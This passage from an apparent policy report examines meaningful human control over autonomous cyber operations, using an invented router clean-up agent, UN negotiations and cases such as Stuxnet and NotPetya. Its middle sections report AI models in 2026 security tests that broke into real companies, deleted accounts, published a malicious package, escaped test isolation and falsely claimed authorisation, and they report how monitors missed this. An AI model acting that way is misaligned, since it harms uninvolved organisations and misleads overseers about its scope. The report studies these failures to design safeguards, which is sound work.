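The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, with examples such as software that identifies targets for airstrikes or recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make escalation more likely. That concern applies at least as strongly to cyber operations, but Klare does not mention any discussion of them.

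The participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not reach consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The pledge would have little effect on an agent that cleans routers. A ban on AI in targeting might affect such an agent if states agreed that choosing a router or server counts as targeting.

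States have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In a separate resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. So the Assembly can state a requirement for human control over one military function without settling the whole debate on AI. This is easier for nuclear weapons than for cyber operations, because few governments would openly defend letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, whereas many want fast, automatic cyber defences.

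### Where the gap lies

In the table, "by implication" means the wording is broad enough to include cyber operations but doesn't mention them as a use of military AI.

| Forum or text | Subject | Is cyber inside? | Is autonomy inside? | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group (GGE) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Mostly left out, with no express exclusion | Yes | Undecided | Definition agreed in September 2026, mandate until 2028 |
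| UN cyber norms | States' conduct in cyberspace | Yes | No | Voluntary | 2015 |
| Working Group's final report | Cyber threats, norms and law | Yes | No, though AI appears as a threat | Not binding in itself | July 2025 |
| Global Mechanism | The same subjects, permanently | Yes | The ICRC has raised it, but states have agreed nothing | No agreed text on autonomy | Since 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Military AI and autonomy | By implication | Yes | Not binding | 2023 |
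| REAIM's *Pathways to Action* | Military AI | By implication | In general terms | Not binding | 2026 |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Military AI, apart from lethal autonomous weapons | By implication | In general terms | Not binding | 2024 and 2025 |

For an AI agent like the ministry's, the main gap is a lack of detail. The cyber norms apply when the agent enters or disables other people's computers, and the Political Declaration and *Pathways to Action* apply because it is military AI, at least in states that have endorsed them. But none of these texts settles whether a person must decide before the agent acts on an outside computer, what that person needs to know, or whether an order to attack a whole class of targets is enough.

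The military AI texts largely do not cover simple automated software without AI, so only the cyber rules apply to it, and those do not address who makes the decision. The United States, China and Russia, which are among the leading cyber powers, are also missing from the list of endorsers in A Coruña.

A government could fairly answer that international texts often leave such details to national policy. States have not adopted a binding rule on human control for autonomous missiles either, but delegates in Geneva have spent years negotiating a text on them. For cyber operations, the ICRC's question is the closest the UN talks have come to a starting point.

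The military AI talks and the Global Mechanism could each take up that question, but the United States stayed away from the military AI exchange in June, and any state can block a decision in the Global Mechanism. Delegates there who share New Zealand's concern about duplication may also prefer to leave the question to another UN body.

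## What meaningful human control requires

Writers on autonomous weapons have worked out in some detail what people must know, decide and be able to stop when a machine uses force, mostly under the term "meaningful human control". Governments have never agreed on a definition, but the main accounts overlap enough to yield five conditions for checking a particular system.

### From Article 36 to Geneva

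*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 paper by the British organisation Article 36 on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. Article 36 wanted people to keep control over individual attacks, and it set three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

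In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for CCW delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes trace the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense, which is why the demand is for "meaningful" control.

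The phrase became a major theme of the CCW's first expert meeting in May 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that it succeeded partly because people without technical knowledge can understand it. Its ambiguity also helped governments with different positions to support it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" also let delegates put off a dispute over what "autonomous" means. The British defence ministry had reserved the word for machines that understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The Pentagon's definition covers many weapons already in use, including Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. A government can ask how much control people need over Iron Dome without first settling whether it is autonomous.

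One of the CCW's 2019 guiding principles is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the consensus stops there, because even supporters of human control disagree about what makes it meaningful.

### How the main accounts differ

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed some of the strictest conditions in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, and enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely side effects. There would also have to be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

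Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked perfect, real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If most accepted weapons fail a test, it reveals little about what autonomy changes. They looked instead at how people control weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. At least 30 countries have supervised defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a separate command for each shot. From such cases they derive three components:

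- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and the military trains its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Roff and Moyes start from control over technology in general and arrive at four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
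- Users have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and where they will use it.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention is possible.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

The two accounts disagree most about stopping a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre think a general requirement to be able to abort or retarget a weapon after launch is unrealistic, because operators can use a missile responsibly if they understand what it will do. Roff and Moyes want some means of "timely" intervention, which could mean within picoseconds or days depending on the technology, but they allow another system or process to provide it. An automatic cut-out would therefore meet their requirement, although its designers don't decide when it trips.

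Roff and Moyes are stricter about how often a person must decide. They require human legal judgement at the tactical level for every attack. A general's approval of a campaign is therefore not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without an order. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians.

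Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled in practical terms what a single attack is. It can include several uses of force against several objects, but it is unclear how far apart these can be or how long the attack can last. If a military treated a week-long search across a whole region as one attack, a commander could satisfy the rule with a single decision. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent militaries from stretching the term this way. This is somewhat circular, since the requirement applies to each attack but also helps to determine what an attack is.

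Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must keep three roles in the use of every weapon, but that the level of control these roles require depends on the weapon and how it is used. As a "fail-safe actor", a person guards against failures that would breach the rules protecting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person bears responsibility for what happens. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, takes the decisions that human dignity reserves for people.

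Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets, because autonomous weapons can behave unexpectedly. States could lower that level only by international agreement, and only for specific weapons and uses. A government that wanted less human control would have to persuade other governments, whereas the US directive requires only the approval of Pentagon officials.

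The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), ask what it means for a person to control anything through a machine. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility on which people control their actions if the actions respond to reasons and come from a process that is their own. This gives them two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
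- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it may do and why others could rightly hold that person responsible.

Suppose a commander wants to spare ambulances, but a drone can't tell them from army trucks. The drone fails the tracking condition, even if the commander launched it personally. If nobody involved understands the drone well enough to foresee the problem, it also fails the tracing condition. Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, so a well-designed weapon could meet both without anyone watching it, even though a remotely piloted one could fail.

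Under all these accounts, meaningful human control takes more than having an operator present or having one press a button without enough information. The accounts differ over whether control lies mainly in a decision just before each attack or in the whole process of building, testing and using the weapon. A decision before each attack is the harder requirement for an autonomous weapon to meet.

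### Judgement and control in the US and Geneva texts

The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the GGE's December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both allow the human role to vary. Article 36 wrote in 2014 that "appropriate" and "human judgement" could express the same or similar ideas as its own phrase, "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also treats the choice of term as less important than its content.

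To maintain human control, the draft from the GGE on LAWS says states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. Under the draft, the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. It should also allow timely deactivation or be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

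In the draft, human judgement and control is a means of complying with international law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish this view from a "maximalist" one, which holds that a weapon could obey all the existing laws of war and still be unacceptable because it lacks human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair also moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This makes it easier for a government to accept the phrase without conceding that the law already requires control.

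The United States still objected. In March 2026 its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It gave several reasons:

- Existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it does not require a fixed standard of control.
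- No single threshold suits every weapon. A defence against drones under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city.
- A fixed threshold could hold back US forces while their adversaries ignored it.
- Too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure the responsibility of commanders.

Judgement and control do not always occur together. An officer who approves every strike a computer recommends, without reading the recommendations, controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. A commander may think carefully before firing a missile, yet be unable to control it after launch. The US wording handles both cases well.

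It deals less well with a commander who, in good faith, deploys a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee. The directive covers that problem with separate duties on testing and limits, but in the phrase the United States proposed in Geneva, only the word "care" covers it.

The Lieber Institute also uses the war in Gaza to question how well flexible standards of judgement work in practice. Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The example is an equally strong objection to a rule that requires only human approval, since the operators did approve the strikes.

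US and Russian diplomats removed safeguards from the GGE's text in September, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised for the news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). The deleted safeguards included requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics, and that a human review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The *Post* noted that several provisions of the Pentagon's own directive resemble the deleted ones. Washington may therefore object less to the safeguards than to accepting them internationally.

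The November mandate leaves the standard for human control open. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that negotiators had considered an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but that those words were removed during the final night.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to apply

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It would only move the argument to the word "meaningful", and diplomats might think they had solved the problem when they had only named it. The concern was still justified in September 2025, when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), states were debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

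Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" indicates that negotiators have to specify what kind of control is necessary. They concede that it may be hard to say in detail how much predictability or information is enough. But people can assess a type of technology against each element separately.

An assessor can identify strengths and weaknesses in human control of a weapon without defining "meaningful". For example, the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, can search an assigned area for up to nine hours, so it is limited in both place and time. But it is poor at telling objects apart, which makes its effects harder to foresee if civilians come near a radar. The commander's information about the area may also be nine hours old when the drone attacks, and a shorter flight would keep that information more current.

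Such an assessment does not always settle whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. A weapon with no accountable user fails under every account that requires one, but most cases are matters of degree. The accounts also disagree on whether strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Horowitz and Scharre would accept a well-understood missile that nobody can recall, while ICRAC's conditions would rule it out. Roff and Moyes expect governments to make these choices politically.

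That makes the phrase incomplete, but it can still be useful. The law of war already requires commanders to judge whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive", without setting a numerical limit. "Appropriate" in the US directive is no more precise than "meaningful", and the Pentagon makes it usable through more specific duties.

### Five conditions

The accounts and official texts can be reduced to five conditions:

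1. **Foreseeable effects.** The people responsible can anticipate what the system will do in the setting where they use it, including how it is likely to fail.
2. **Enough information.** They know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the action is lawful and sensible.
3. **Limits.** The system acts only against certain targets, in a certain place and for a certain time.
4. **A timely chance to intervene.** Someone or something can stop the system before it does unacceptable damage.
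5. **A person who answers for the result.** An identifiable person had enough understanding and authority to bear responsibility fairly.

The conditions depend on one another. Tight limits make effects easier to foresee and reduce how much information a commander needs. A chance to intervene helps little if the operator doesn't understand what the system is doing. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots called users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control.

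| Account or text | Foreseeable effects | Information | Limits | Intervention | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Planners know the weapon's effects | Adequate | Not listed | Not listed | Required |
| ICRAC (2014) | Time to consider side effects | Full awareness | Not listed | Rapid abort | Not listed |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Testing and training | Enough to ensure lawfulness | One of several design considerations | Not required after launch | Follows from informed decisions |
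| Roff and Moyes | Predictable, reliable technology | Aim, technology and setting | Limits on setting, one attack at a time | By a person, process or system | Required |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Someone can understand them | System responds to relevant facts | Not listed | Not listed | Required |
| US directive | Realistic testing | Training and clear interfaces | Time and area | Ways to switch functions off | Duty of care |
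| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Anticipated and controlled | Understanding through testing and training | Targets, time, area and number of engagements | Deactivation, or an automatic equivalent | Required |

The table omits Amoroso and Tamburrini because they would set most of these requirements weapon by weapon. The fail-safe role they describe relates mainly to intervention, and the accountability role to responsibility.

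The condition on intervention is the most disputed. Many ordinary missiles would fail it if a person always had to be able to stop the attack. But if any automatic shutoff were enough, a system could meet the condition without a person having any control during the attack. The wording above allows either kind of intervention, because which one is appropriate depends on how much damage the system can do before a person can react.

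### Human life and dignity

Some supporters of human control want a person to decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre cite Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, among those who think decisions such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage are moral judgements that people should make. They also cite the scholar Peter Asaro, who bases this requirement partly on the rights to human dignity in the Geneva Conventions. On this view, a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as an object to process, because it cannot understand what it means to take a life.

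The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day comply with the law of war better than soldiers, since they feel no fear or anger. He acknowledged daunting technical problems, such as telling targets apart, and did not assume success. If machines did become better at complying, a rule requiring human decisions could lead to more deaths. Supporters of the dignity argument have to accept those deaths or explain why they would not occur.

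Ordinary warfare is also a problem for the dignity argument, because an artillery crew may kill soldiers whom nobody has seen or considered individually. If dignity required someone to consider each victim, much of accepted warfare would violate it, as would autonomous weapons. The argument is more plausible if dignity requires only that a person decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for that decision.

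In that form, dignity mainly supports two of the five conditions, information and responsibility. Someone has to understand that the attack will kill people, decide that it is justified and answer for it. The other three conditions, foreseeable effects, limits and a chance to intervene, mainly guard against mistakes. They protect property and services as well as lives, so they do not depend on dignity.

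The dignity argument is much weaker when the target is a machine, because a radar has no dignity for software to violate by selecting it. International practice partly reflects this difference. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that Iron Dome's autonomy has gone largely unchallenged in international talks because the system attacks incoming rockets. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

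Information and responsibility still matter for attacks on machines, but for other reasons. A commander needs information to tell whether civilians depend on the machine. Responsibility matters because the machine's owner may be entitled to an explanation or compensation if the attack was a mistake. The argument that a person should consider each target individually, even when the software is reliable, weakens the most.

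It weakens less when an attack on a machine can also kill people, such as a radar's crew or the patient in the earlier hospital example. Nobody chose that patient as a target, so the objection to machines choosing human targets does not apply directly. But if officials could have foreseen such a death, someone had to decide whether the attack was worth that risk, and Heyns wanted to reserve that kind of moral judgement for people.

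## Limiting targets, place and duration in computer networks

A missile has physical limits that no order needs to specify. It runs out of fuel, damages things within a known distance and explodes only once. Software can copy itself, reach another continent in a fraction of a second and keep running until someone stops it. The first three conditions of meaningful human control are foreseeable effects, enough information, and limits on targets, place and time. Because software lacks a missile's physical limits, developers and commanders have to build much of what these conditions require for an autonomous cyber response.

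### Foreseeable effects

Engineers can fire a warhead on a test range, measure the damage and expect roughly the same from the next one. The effects of software depend much more on its surroundings. The same command may remove a file from one router and crash another that runs an older version of the manufacturer's software. Developers can compensate by testing on copies of the machines they expect the software to encounter, by making the software check a machine's configuration before acting, and by choosing reversible actions.

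Stuxnet, the malware used at Natanz, had an unusually strict configuration check. The security company Symantec analyzed the code in 2010 and 2011 and found that one part of the payload (the code that does the damage) acted only on a certain type of Siemens industrial controller. The controller also had to be running at least 33 frequency converters, which set motor speeds, from either of two manufacturers, and the motors had to be turning at speeds that few industrial processes use.

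Stuxnet's developers, widely thought to be the United States and Israel, had less control over where it spread. They programmed each copy on a USB stick to delete itself after infecting three computers, and the code to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Even so, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, some 40% of them outside Iran. The oil company Chevron later said that Stuxnet had reached its network without doing damage. Most owners outside Natanz lost little beyond the cost of removing it, because its payload acted only on a narrow set of systems.

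NotPetya spread widely and had no such narrow payload. According to the US and British governments, the Russian military hid this malware in a June 2017 update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya encrypted computers and left no workable way to restore them, and it spread by itself through the internal networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and also hit Rosneft, a Russian oil company. A rough White House estimate, reported by *Wired* in 2018, put the damage at more than $10 billion, and Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million.

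The attackers could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that the attackers' back door in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each company using the program, so they could tell whose computers they had reached. They may not have cared about victims abroad. NotPetya is therefore poor evidence of how well a careful government could contain a worm (software that copies itself from machine to machine), though it does show how far an uncontained one can travel through ordinary business connections.

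The ministry in the invented example can avoid most of this risk because its agent does not need to copy itself. The agent can contact each of the 400 routers from the ministry's own computers. A ban on self-copying is easy to state and fairly easy to test, and it removes the main reason Stuxnet and NotPetya reached so many computers that were not their targets.

The agent could still damage the routers it enters. US authorities faced a similar problem in December 2023, after hackers working for the Chinese state had hijacked hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. With a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware, known as the KV Botnet, and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled it. The Justice Department said that the government had tested the operation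 extensively on the relevant models and that the operation did not disturb the routers' normal functions. Owners could undo the block by restarting their router, but that left it open to reinfection.

The FBI had advantages that the ministry's agent lacks. Most of its targets came from two manufacturers, and people tested the commands before they were sent. The hypothetical attack comes through a mix of routers in 12 countries, and some may be models that nobody has tested. A commander could order the agent to avoid untested models, which would make its effects more foreseeable but let part of the attack continue.

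### Information about the target

Before launching a radar-hunting drone, a commander can use maps and satellite images to check whether a village is next to the radar. For a router or server, the nearest equivalents are its network address, the registration record for that address and details of the software it runs. An address doesn't reliably identify a machine, because internet providers reassign addresses and many customers may share one. It also doesn't show who depends on the machine, such as the hospital in the earlier example.

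A configuration check gives better evidence than an address, because the agent looks for the malware itself. But the agent usually has to enter the machine to make the check. Stuxnet had to be on a computer before its code could rule that computer out as a target, and the ministry's agent would have to break into an uninvolved router to find that the malware wasn't there. The check therefore limits which machines the agent changes, but not which ones it enters. An attacker who knows what the agent looks for can also plant the same traces on someone else's machine.

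Tests by several AI companies in 2026 showed that an agent can be wrong about where it is, which is a more basic problem. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment. All four happened in exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of its prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

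In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find what it was looking for on its assigned target. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, took data from its systems and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user account. The model's written reasoning described the company as real but also treated it as part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When researchers replayed the runs and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had.

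Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in May, in a test whose fictional target shared a name with a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems and stopped once it identified them as real. Google said the incidents caused no damage, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its testing partner, according to *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (CBS News). The partner, Irregular, had also run the tests for Anthropic and Google.

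Claude Mythos 5 made the most serious error about its surroundings. It published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise, and the model then entered that company's database. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it later concluded that the internet was simulated.

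Mythos 5 had enough evidence to recognise that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models read evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. The later view is better supported because it draws on replays in which researchers changed the evidence, although the replays could not reproduce the original conditions perfectly.

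Officials who rely on an agent's account of its surroundings can share its mistakes. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. To satisfy the condition on information, the ministry would need evidence independent of the agent, such as an internet provider's confirmation that a router is sending hostile traffic.

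The tests differ from a military operation in ways that could lower or raise the risk. A military agent would normally know that it was on the real internet, so the confusion about simulation is less likely, though it could still misjudge who owns a machine or whether it has permission to enter. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but the ministry would be giving its agent something close to that instruction. The ministry might also have to remove the filters against hacking in Anthropic's public models, because they could block the router clean-up too.

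### Limits on targets and place

The simplest limit on targets is a list of permitted addresses. The ministry can write the list into the agent's instructions or enforce it with separate equipment, such as a firewall that lets the agent's traffic reach only the 400 routers.

Instructions alone are unreliable. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing before its next step, in 55% when it had taken one step since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The reminders came in the middle of an attack, so a clear list of permitted targets given at the start may work better. But the runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and an agent working through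 400 routers could also take many steps after reading its orders.

A notice on the target restrained the model less than an order from the operator. In replays of the Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading. A firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The ICRC has proposed a digital emblem to mark medical and humanitarian systems, like the red cross on an ambulance. Results from one model aren't enough to show how well the emblem would work, but they suggest that it would need to be combined with other limits.

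A firewall does not depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. But permitted machines may connect to others. In two of the incidents, the models reached the internet through machines inside the exercise. Every router in the invented example could provide a similar route, since its purpose is to pass traffic on. The ministry could use its firewall to confirm that the agent had contacted only listed routers, but not that it had gone no further. Developers would also have to prevent the agent from connecting onward from those routers.

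Isolation can also fail. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

In computer networks, limits on place are weaker than lists of targets. A commander who confines a drone to a stretch of open sea knows that few civilians will be there. A range of network addresses gives no such assurance, because adjacent addresses in a commercial data centre may belong to unrelated customers. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and began searching the neighbouring addresses. It mistook unrelated organisations' machines for other participants' targets.

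The ministry could instead limit its agent by country, as the FBI did when it cleaned only routers in the United States. Services that match addresses to countries are often right but can be wrong, and a machine in one country may serve people in another. A country limit helps the ministry control whose sovereignty the agent might infringe, but does little to help it predict whom the agent will harm.

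### Limits on time

A drone's search ends when its fuel runs out, but software needs a deadline written into its code, such as the stop date in Stuxnet. That deadline depends on the clock of the computer the software runs on, so the software can stay active past it if the clock is wrong. If the agent runs on the ministry's own machines, the ministry can instead cut off its power, network access or computing allowance.

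Legal permission can also expire. The FBI used nine successive warrants to delete PlugX, malware that the US government linked to Chinese state hackers, from about 4,258 American computers. The first warrant dated from August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Each time a warrant expired, officials who wanted to continue had to ask a judge for another, and the judge, who was outside the operation, could refuse.

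A deadline has to apply to the agent's task as well as its target. When Anthropic's research model was tested, the test system automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours, but the model kept running. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems before it recognised that the company was real and stopped. This may have been luck, since the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. When researchers gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four steps of losing the target.

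In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing allowance, which, like fuel, limited how long the run could last but did not prevent harm before then.

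Deadlines also don't limit effects that outlast the agent. Switching off Mythos 5 after it had published the harmful package would not have removed the package from PyPI, whose own security systems took it down. Data that an agent deletes before its deadline stays deleted afterwards. Deadlines therefore work best for actions whose effects are temporary, such as when the FBI blocked communications until the owner restarted the router.

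### If 2% of the routers are wrong

Suppose that 2% of the 400 routers on the agent's list are misidentified. If the agent acts on the whole list, it alters 400 × 0.02 = 8 uninvolved devices. The harm depends on the action and on what each device is for.

| Action | Household router | Router that carries a clinic's patient alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address until the next restart | Probably nobody notices | Harmless unless the alarms use that address |
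| Crash the router for an hour | No internet for an hour | A patient could die, although the router recovers |
| Erase the router's software permanently | The owner needs a repair or a new router | The clinic could lose its alarms until someone replaces the router |

The middle row shows why reversibility is a weak limit. The agent or the owner can restore the machine, but nobody can undo what happened to people while it was down. Reversal also requires someone to notice the problem and know how to fix it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by late July had not detected the intrusions on their own. The FBI arranged to notify the owners of the routers it had cleaned, and the ministry would need to do the same.

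Suppose each router has a 10% chance of crashing when the agent cleans it, whether or not it carries the malware. Among the eight misidentified devices, the expected number of crashes is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Among the 392 routers that really are hijacked, the expected number is about 39, and their owners have done nothing wrong either. Perfect identification would spare eight households an intrusion, but it would prevent only a small share of the crashes.

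The same is true of critical devices. If one router in 100 carries something as important as the clinic's alarms, there is about an 8% chance that the eight include such a router and about a 98% chance that the full 400 do. These calculations treat each router as independent, but a real fault would probably affect every router of the same model, so crashes would come in clusters.

Working in batches helps catch crashes more than mistaken identity. Suppose the agent cleans 20 routers and then pauses. If cleaning crashes 10% of routers, there is about an 88% chance that at least one crashes in that first batch, before the agent touches the other 380. If the agent misidentifies 2% of routers, there is only a 33% chance that the batch includes a wrong one. Even then, a wrongly cleaned router may keep working, so nobody learns of the error.

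A configuration check can reduce the number of wrong devices that the agent changes. If the check mistakenly finds malware on 5% of clean routers, the agent would alter an average of 0.4 of the eight clean routers, though it would still enter all of them. This assumes that the address list and the check fail for different reasons. If an internet provider's maintenance tool resembled the malware and caused both errors, the agent would alter all eight.

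The 2% figure also holds only for a fixed list. Suppose the order instead covers any router with the malware, and the agent examines a million routers, of which 400 are infected. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean routers would flag about 1,000 of them. Even if the agent found every infected router, about 71% of the routers it flagged and altered would be clean. A cap of 400 devices would limit the damage, but most of those 400 could still be clean.

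### Which limits carry over

| Limit | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of individual targets, enforced outside the agent | Well | Equipment can block other direct connections, if the agent can't travel onward through a target |
| Cap on the number of targets | Well | It bounds the total even when identification is poor |
| Ban on self-copying | Well | Testers can check it, and it prevents spread like Stuxnet's |
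| Deadline for the agent's activity | Well | The ministry can switch off the machines it runs on |
| Configuration check | Weakly | The agent usually has to enter a machine to make it |
| Reversible action | Weakly | Restoring a machine does not undo harm to people |
| Limit by country or address range | Weakly | Location reveals little about who depends on a machine |
| Scope written only into the agent's instructions | Weakly | The agent may stop following it as it works |
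| Physical distance as protection for bystanders | Not at all | Harm follows network connections, and people far away may depend on the machine |

The limits that carry over well do so partly because they leave the agent less to decide. An agent that sends a tested command to 400 listed routers, and can reach nothing else, resembles the directive's semi-autonomous weapons more than its autonomous ones. Such an agent may be enough for the router clean-up if the ministry has time to draw up the list.

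These limits help less with disabling the attacker's server. A list with one address, a cap of one target and a short deadline would keep the agent from attacking other machines, but not from shutting down a hospital's records on that server. Someone has to find out what else the server does before anyone approves disabling it.

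## Human approval and intervention at machine speed

An intruder's software can spread through a network while the officer on duty is still reading the first alert, so defenders who wait for that officer may lose the network. This is the main argument for letting software respond by itself, and it challenges the last two conditions of meaningful human control: a timely chance to intervene and a person who answers for the result.

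### How fast intruders move

Security companies often measure breakout time, which is how long intruders take to get from the first computer they break into to others on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time among criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of the break-in.

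AI agents now run whole operations at that pace. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive who described an agent working for a group called VAULT PANDA that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and steal data.

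The strongest version of the speed argument also covers action against computers outside the defender's network. A firewall protects only the ministry, and only against known addresses. In the invented example, an attacker who loses 400 routers could switch to 400 others, and may be using the same server against hospitals that can't defend themselves. Disabling the server could protect all the victims at once, but the attacker may have moved to another one by the time an officer approves the action.

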